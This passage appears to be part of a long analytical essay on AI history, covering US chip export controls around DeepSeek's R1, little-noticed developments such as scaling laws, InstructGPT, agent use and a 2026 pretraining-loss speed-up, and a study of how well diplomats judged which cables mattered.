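The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022, covering chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Officials expected this to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. This account comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

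The officials didn't know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. AI chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let the manufacturer switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in its A100 chip to slow its connections to below one of the two limits, and sold the result as the A800. It also made the H800, a lightly re-engineered version of the newer H100. Both kept their full processing power. According to CSIS, officials understood the problem by December 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. In the year before the ban, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips with other uses.

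Regular tightening was already expected. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the 2023 rules by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that updates would follow at least once a year.

Nvidia responded to the ban with the H20, which has much less processing power but fast access to a large memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the component that gives the H20 this advantage, but did not restrict the H20 itself.

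The last round of export controls came in the week before R1's release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. A second rule made it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had unknowingly produced more than two million pieces of AI chips for front companies of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to CSIS's government sources.

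### Which chips DeepSeek used

DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until autumn 2023. The design of V3 supports this account, because many of its efficiencies compensate for slow connections between chips, the H800's particular weakness. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls.

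Other accounts differ. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s, 10,000 A100s and at least 10,000 H100s, which have never been sold legally in China. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. If so, DeepSeek had a strong motive to hide it. Singapore arrested three people in a case about Nvidia chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, writes that the three had allegedly sold chips to DeepSeek (FDD (2025)), while CSIS mentions only smuggling to China.

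DeepSeek could have trained V3 on legal chips alone, so the dispute over whether it also had smuggled ones matters less than it seems for judging the controls. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, which would have taken about 57 days. By SemiAnalysis's figures, that is a fifth of the H800s DeepSeek owned. Smuggled H100s would still have helped with earlier experiments and with serving users.

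*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by two researchers at the policy institute RAND, argues that DeepSeek would have struggled if BIS had banned the H800 sooner. DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. Since the H800 matches the H100 in processing power, replacing 2,048 H800s would have taken about 13,700 H20s, if the chips were otherwise equally efficient. That many would have been expensive, but SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek had more than twice as many. An earlier ban would probably have delayed V3 and made it more expensive, but not prevented it, unless BIS had also banned the H20.

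### The H20 restriction

Politicians linked R1 to the H20 within days. In a January 2025 letter that discusses DeepSeek, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked the administration to consider controlling the H20 as part of its review of export controls. Trump had ordered that review on 20 January, before R1 caused alarm in Washington.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to run the Commerce Department, told senators on 29 January that Nvidia's chips "drive their DeepSeek model" and promised a very strong response (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'*, 2025). When senators asked in writing how he would get the export controls right, he pointed to Trump's review (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025).

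On 9 April, eleven weeks after R1's release, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and took a charge of $5.5 billion. Officials told Nvidia the licence was needed because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Because they informed the company directly instead of publishing a rule, they never had to explain the decision at length.

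*Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, presents the H20 restriction as a response to DeepSeek. The link is plausible, because R1 both made the chip more valuable to China and drew attention to it. Generating R1's long reasoning requires fast memory, which the H20 has, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

But officials had other reasons to act. The Biden administration had discussed restricting the H20. RAND also pointed out that blocking sales of high-bandwidth memory made little sense while Nvidia could sell chips that contained it. The trade war is another possible cause, since Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% on the same day that the government told Nvidia about the H20 restriction.

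The House Select Committee on China's report on DeepSeek, announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), seems to connect R1 to the chip restriction. But it appeared on 16 April, a week after the decision, too late to have caused it. R1 probably made the restriction come sooner than it otherwise would have. Without R1, an administration so willing to bargain over chips might not have imposed it at all.

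### Sales resume on the American side

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department said the rule stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to the rule, and their objections probably influenced the decision more than R1 did, since alarm about Chinese AI was, if anything, a reason to keep it.

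The H20 restriction lasted three months. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, days after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump. Lutnick, who had promised to stop DeepSeek from using American chips, now argued that selling weaker ones would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also said the licences were part of a trade deal over magnets. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and had restricted exports of them in April. Lutnick's statement is evidence that trade talks and Chinese retaliation contributed to the reversal. The effect of Nvidia's lobbying is harder to measure, but Huang had argued for the same policy in public.

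The House committee objected in an 18 July letter to Lutnick, citing its DeepSeek report (House Select Committee on China (2025)), but the objection had no visible effect.

Trade talks also led the Bureau of Industry and Security to suspend the subsidiaries rule it had issued in September 2025. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) followed a truce between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in which China put off new controls on rare earths.

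In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, with the government taking a 25% cut. He said this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The Bureau of Industry and Security formalised the policy on 13 January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect two days later. Under the rule, officials judge each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that sending the chips through the United States for testing lets the government charge a 25% tariff on them.

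The rule's background section justifies the change as necessary to maintain American leadership in AI and never mentions DeepSeek. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A year after R1's release, the United States was thus willing to sell China much better chips than it had been when the model came out.

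### Beijing's block and the position in late 2026

China then declined most of the chips. Its authorities had already told companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns, and they did the same with the H200. By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company, according to Brookings. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries under Chinese import licences in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company has to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

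Approvals are therefore weak evidence of deliveries. Records released on 19 November show applications to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). But the approved licences carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

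Brookings suggests several reasons for Beijing's refusal. China has shut out better foreign products before to protect a domestic industry. It kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own card network, UnionPay, caught up. The H20 episode also showed that Washington could withdraw a chip after Chinese companies had come to rely on it. If R1 contributed to the April restriction, it also contributed indirectly to Beijing's distrust of American supply, though Beijing wanted its own chips long before then.

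Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

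The official reason for the rule, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using rented computers to get round the limits on shipments. The announcement adds, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The announcement came days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). The scandal drew attention to how chips reach China, but Congress had been considering limits on remote access long before it. R1's release almost two years earlier poorly explains the rule's timing.

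### Three lessons from one model

Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed or even backfired. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Yasir Atalan argued more mildly, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, that controls can limit how widely China offers AI services but cannot stop innovation, and called for narrower controls with better enforcement.

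RAND concluded the opposite, that the controls had been too loose and too late. So did the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. The senators blamed corporate lobbying for the delay in banning the H800.

RAND has a good reply to the claim that scarcity produced R1's efficiency. Over the previous 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Most of those 18 or so halvings, which together make a reduction of about 262,000-fold, came before any export controls. If scarcity were the main source of good ideas, small startups would lead the field instead of companies with hundreds of thousands of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban,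 not money.

CSIS also argues that the controls could help American developers even if they did nothing to slow DeepSeek. Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC made for it, so each chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

These arguments weaken the claim that controls helped China, but they don't show how much the controls hurt it. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. R1 is also a poor test of the later controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first version allowed.

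The third reading is that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Brookings reports that DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But China had already ordered government bodies to replace foreign technology within three years before the 2022 controls. American restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, also set back its AI chips by temporarily cutting it off from TSMC. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce, and we can't tell from R1 which effect is larger.

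People mostly took R1 as support for what they already believed. The House committee wrote that DeepSeek's use of the H800 "demonstrates what the Select Committee has long argued", namely that the government should update the controls often. Lutnick, who favoured tariffs, said R1 had shown that export controls without tariffs were like "whack-a-mole" (Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*).

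### The race and the Sputnik comparison

American officials were talking about a technological race with China long before R1. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

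The Sputnik comparison had also been used often before. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that China had a Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2021 the top American general, Mark Milley, said a Chinese hypersonic missile test was close to a Sputnik moment.

After R1, talk of a race became more specific, with politicians and companies naming DeepSeek as a rival. On 27 January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Senator John Curtis called its model "TikTok on steroids", according to his office. In March OpenAI cited DeepSeek in a submission to the White House as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but Trump ordered it on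 23 January, before the market fall made R1 famous. These examples are too few to show whether talk of a race became more frequent.

R1 also changed beliefs about how close China was to the United States in AI. CSIS argues that R1's efficiency was in line with existing trends, and that the surprise was that it came from a Chinese laboratory whose researchers had received almost all their training in China. R1 appeared only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Earlier warnings that the United States could lose its lead had relied largely on forecasts, but now anyone could download a Chinese model and compare it with an American one.

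Atalan rejects the Sputnik comparison because DeepSeek depended on American chips and published its results, while the Soviet Union built its satellite independently and in secret. He also argues that AI competition has many successive steps, so no one can win it with a single launch. The political responses differed too. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created NASA and a new military research agency, and Congress had passed a large education programme. R1 led to no comparable institution or law. Stargate, the largest American AI project announced the month R1 came out, was already in preparation before the release.

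Brookings goes further and doubts that Beijing is pursuing the same goal as the United States. It says Chinese authorities care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model, and accept being some months behind while they develop their own chips. Chinese AI companies want more computing power, so this describes the government's priorities better than theirs.

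Talk of a race with China also doesn't point to any particular policy. American officials used it to justify withholding the H20 chip from China in April 2025 and selling it there by July, so their growing worry about China was not enough to predict whether they would tighten or loosen the controls.

### How much R1 changed policy

The controls changed course around January 2025, but Trump's approach to trade explains the change much better than R1 does. From 2022 until then, BIS had tightened them in four rounds without a major loosening. Since then, it has loosened them at least as often as it has tightened them, whereas alarm about R1 should have produced steadily tighter controls. A simple test for a trend break might pick out the month of R1's release, but Trump took office on the day R1 was released.

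The H20 restriction is the strongest candidate for a major effect of R1. The timing fits and R1 made the restriction more likely, but it did not last. The change in how Americans saw Chinese AI has lasted longer, though it would probably have come within months without R1, since other Chinese developers were close behind.

The effects easiest to trace to DeepSeek are also the smallest. Within about two weeks of the market fall, Italy blocked its app over privacy concerns, and Texas and Australia banned it from government devices.

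## Important developments that were not hailed at the time

ChatGPT, the OpenAI board crisis and R1 each made headlines around the world within about a week of happening. To judge whether the most publicized developments are the ones that matter, we also need to look at some that mattered but got little attention at the time. Hindsight makes it easy to choose examples that suit any argument, so this section includes only developments that had a large, documented effect later and that general news outlets barely covered in the month they happened.

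This rule reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. It leaves out the thousands of obscure papers and products that came to nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how often an ignored development turns out to be important. The four cases here are the scaling laws, instruction training, the growth of agent use and a recent speed-up in pretraining, though the last two meet the conditions less neatly. DeepSeek's V3 and the EU Council's 2022 drafts on general-purpose AI would also be candidates.

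### Scaling laws

On 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan, ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, posted a paper about how language models improve as they grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as they increased the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ or the amount of computation $C$:

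$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance, and $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times as much, or about a million times.

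Those returns look poor, but they were predictable, so a developer could train a few cheap models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data.

OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the study. OpenAI trained it on unusually little text for its size, as the study had recommended. The models behind ChatGPT were developed from GPT-3.

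Some of the advice turned out to be wrong. Researchers at Google's DeepMind concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation should make each about 3.2 times larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, not universal theorems, and adds a lower limit on the loss. But developers still use small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

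General newspapers seem to have ignored "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" when it appeared in January 2020. GPT-3 got much more attention that summer, when people could read what it wrote. Loss is an abstract number, and even the researchers who measured it didn't know what a model with lower loss would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as one can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies produced it.

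### Training models to follow instructions

GPT-3 could continue text, but it often failed to do what a user asked. Jan Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue.

OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, announced on 27 January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes three steps:

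1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trains GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version of the second step, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

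$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% if the scores differ by 1 and 88% if they differ by 2. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

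*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. By the scaling law for parameters, a model 135 times larger should have a loss about 31% lower, so training on users' preferences helped users more than a large advantage in predicting text. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task.

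This training used less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining, so OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training also made the model worse at some academic language tests, but OpenAI mostly corrected this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

Ten months after InstructGPT, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built with the same method. A retrospective published by freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, now ranks the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT among the most important in the history of AI.

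InstructGPT only just meets the condition on news coverage. Axios ran a short item on the day of the announcement and pointed readers to a longer article in MIT Technology Review. Most other coverage was in the technology press. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) and VentureBeat both presented it largely as a way to make GPT-3 less toxic. Reducing toxicity was one of OpenAI's aims, but on some measures of harmful output InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. Its larger advantage was that people could use it without any skill in writing prompts.

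### The growth of agent use

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and uses other software along the way. To answer a question about the temperature in Rome, for example, the model makes a plan, sends a request to a weather service, reads the reply and writes an answer. A programming agent repeats this cycle many times as it opens files, edits them and runs tests.

Borri and colleagues measured agent use in their OpenRouter data as the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling an outside tool. That share was close to zero in early 2024, rose sharply through 2025 and reached 52.2% in April 2026. Ordinary use grew too, to about 7.5 trillion tokens a week, more than 600 times the total for all requests in the first week of 2024.

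A share of tokens is not a share of work, however. A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to send it the whole history of the task again at every step. If the first request has $p$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, the input over $n$ steps is

$$np + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

An agent that processes 5,000 tokens at its first step and 1,000 more at each later step will process 290,000 tokens over 20 steps, although the task contains only 24,000 tokens of different text, because it rereads the earlier text each time. Providers store the repeated part and charge less for it. By April 2026, these stored tokens made up 40% to 50% of all use, and agents' share of spending had risen much more slowly than their share of tokens.

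The definition also includes some use that is barely agentic, such as a single weather query, and misses some real agent use, such as the last request of a long programming task if the model only reports that it has finished. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and many of its users are developers, so agents probably account for a larger share of use there than among the general public.

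Despite these reservations, the growth was large and changed how some people work. Borri and colleagues cite research on the programming tool Cursor, which found that agents shift programmers' effort from writing code to supervising it. Firms whose shares tend to rise when agent use rises earned slightly higher returns, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

No single month stands out in the growth of agent use. The Cursor research found that agent use rises sharply after new models come out, but total token use on OpenRouter has no obvious jump at any single event. The share returns in the same data were more concentrated in release weeks. News outlets did cover individual agent products, so only the growth in use meets the condition of not being hailed at the time, since it had no specific date for reporters to write about.

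### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The speed-up in pretraining differs from the other three cases because outsiders could not measure it when it began. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned when the board fired Altman and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that much of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that developers should track how well their models do this.

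Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

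OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis published two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They used a trend-break regression without a jump in level, which makes the lines meet at the break, and chose the break date that left the smallest errors, February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

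The scaling laws show how unusual this is. Suppose that computation grows at a steady rate $g$ and that the loss approaches a floor $L_\infty$. The loss then falls at the speed

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha g\,(L - L_\infty)$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent for computation. As the loss nears the floor, the fall should slow down. To make it 7.1 times as fast, $g$ has to rise at least 7.1-fold, counting better methods as extra computation. If effective computation had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 137-fold every year.

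A change this large is unlikely to be noise, but its date and size depend on a handful of models released in 2026. The slow period before it also partly reflects what OpenAI chose to release. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, scored little better than GPT-4 from early 2023. But GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 later did. OpenAI could therefore already build a much better predictor a year before the estimated break, though an expensive one.

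The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of code was small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. If the same text is divided into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher. Such a change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not have produced a fall in 2026.

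gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. They argue that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 similarly. If this explanation is right, the rapid fall will end once OpenAI has caught up. The more alarming explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research, in which case the fall could continue or accelerate. Both may be partly right, and a few more models should help to distinguish between them.

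The effects of the lower loss are also hard to isolate, because reinforcement learning improves models without changing their pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but bad at predicting ordinary text. The newest models combine better pretraining with more reinforcement learning, so the case only provisionally meets the condition of a large later effect.

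Different measures also give different dates for the acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once on this index, but more than a year apart.

| Series | Estimated break | Speed after the break | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, capability index | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times as fast | nostalgebraist |
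| Anthropic's models, capability index | Late 2025 | About 2 times as fast | nostalgebraist |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast | Cotra and colleagues |

The first break coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four capability measures it checked. nostalgebraist suspects that the second break is the same change reaching Anthropic later. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's researchers, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the second break. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,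 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

News outlets were covering AI progress in February 2026. On the 25th, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the excitement and unease over a METR graph that showed AI's software development ability doubling about every seven months. Journalists could report on that graph because METR published it, while OpenAI kept its pretraining figures private for another nine months.

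### Whether specialists had noticed

One objection is that experts hailed all these developments and only the general public missed them. If so, the cases would show only that the two audiences differed, not whether important developments go unrecognised.

The objection is strongest for InstructGPT. Specialists had been working towards it for years, publishing work on learning from human preferences in 2017 and 2020. NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, accepted *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* in 2022. But specialists welcomed it mainly as progress on alignment. Even OpenAI, which knew the method best, launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become a mass product.

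It also works fairly well for the scaling laws. The people who most needed to understand the paper worked at OpenAI, and they acted on it by building GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the paper, later co-founded Anthropic. In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that loss is useful for forecasting how capable a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data.

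The AI industry hailed agents before many people used them. Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for "the agentic era". At the time, agents still accounted for a small share of use on OpenRouter. Their use later grew without a comparable announcement.

The objection is weakest for the fall in pretraining loss. gw argues that the main facts were already public, and people who followed Brockman's remarks closely could have guessed that pretraining was improving again. They could not have known by how much. Raschka recalls that reinforcement learning got most of the attention, while pretraining seemed boring. The division here was mainly between OpenAI's staff and everyone else, including most specialists.

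### Which of them were turning points

The scaling laws are the best candidate for a missed turning point. They gave OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on one very large model when most groups were still trying many designs at a smaller scale, and the practice has lasted. Others would soon have discovered the laws without OpenAI. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and another group published similar predictions at about the same time as Kaplan and McCandlish. But other groups were not willing to bet so much money on the result. OpenAI was probably already preparing GPT-3 when Kaplan and McCandlish's paper came out, so the turning point was most likely an internal decision some months earlier, which has no public date.

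Instruction training was a gradual change, though it is often convenient to date it to January 2022, when OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default. OpenAI had by then offered early versions to customers for more than a year. Other researchers were also training models to follow instructions, using collections of academic language tasks. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of two such models, FLAN and T0, but the comparison used requests from OpenAI's own customers. Without InstructGPT, ChatGPT might have come later or been less pleasant to use, but the field was already moving toward instruction training.

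The growth of agent use was even more clearly gradual. It depended on better models, cheaper tokens and software that let models call tools, and several companies supplied each of these. If any one release had not happened, agent use would probably have grown in much the same way.

The fall in pretraining loss, which only OpenAI could see at the time, has the sharpest break of the four, but a trend break becomes a turning point only if it lasts. If gw is right, OpenAI had delayed two years of gradual progress and the fall will soon slow. If AI is now doing much of the research and the rapid fall continues, early 2026 may prove to be the most important turning point.

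## How well people at the time judged which events mattered

The best general evidence on whether people can recognise important events as they happen comes from diplomacy. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) compared what American diplomats treated as important in the 1970s with what historians later selected. They used 1,952,029 cables sent between the State Department and its embassies from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

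Risi and colleagues inferred how important diplomats thought each cable was from how the diplomats had labelled it, since nobody had asked them to predict what historians would choose. A high secrecy classification or a request for the president's attention raised a cable's score, and a label for routine administration lowered it. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. But across the whole collection, historians were only four percentage points more likely to choose the highest-scoring cables than the lowest-scoring ones.

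Risi and colleagues then counted the errors among the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians chose 168. They treated a cable as flagged if it scored above the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against misses. They also trained a machine-learning model on cables from the previous six years, including their text, to see whether an observer with more information could have done better.

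| | Flagged and later chosen | Flagged but not chosen | Chosen but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Historians chose only 2.2% of the cables that the diplomats had flagged. That was still about 42 times the share they chose overall, so the diplomats' judgement was much better than chance and yet nearly always wrong. Both can be true because important cables were so rare. If $h$ is the share of important items that people flag and $f$ is the share of unimportant items that they flag, then

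$$\frac{\text{flagged and important}}{\text{flagged and unimportant}} = \frac{h}{f} \times \frac{\text{important}}{\text{unimportant}}$$

In 1979 $h$ was 10.1% and $f$ was 0.23%, so a flag multiplied the odds that a cable was important by about 43. But there were 1,914 unimportant cables for every important one, so the odds that a flagged cable was important were still only about 1 to 44. With the same $h$ and $f$ but only 50 unimportant cables for every important one, 46% of flagged cables would have been important. AI companies and researchers announce thousands of models, papers and products a year, and few of them can be turning points. We should therefore expect most claims of a turning point to be wrong, even when the people who make them have good judgement.

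The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even a perfectly informed observer could not judge an event's historical significance at the time, because that significance depends on what happens later. The machine-learning model's misses fit this argument. The model gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified, administrative cable about a policy against hiring gay people. Historians chose that cable because they knew how the gay rights movement had developed since.

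The study probably makes the diplomats look somewhat worse than they were. Diplomats use an urgent label to request action, and they can be right to do so in a crisis that is soon settled and forgotten. Historians also had no need to publish every cable on the same subject. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct choices. Even so, Scientific American reported that Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, saw "a kind of narcissism of the present" in the false alarms.

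### OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT

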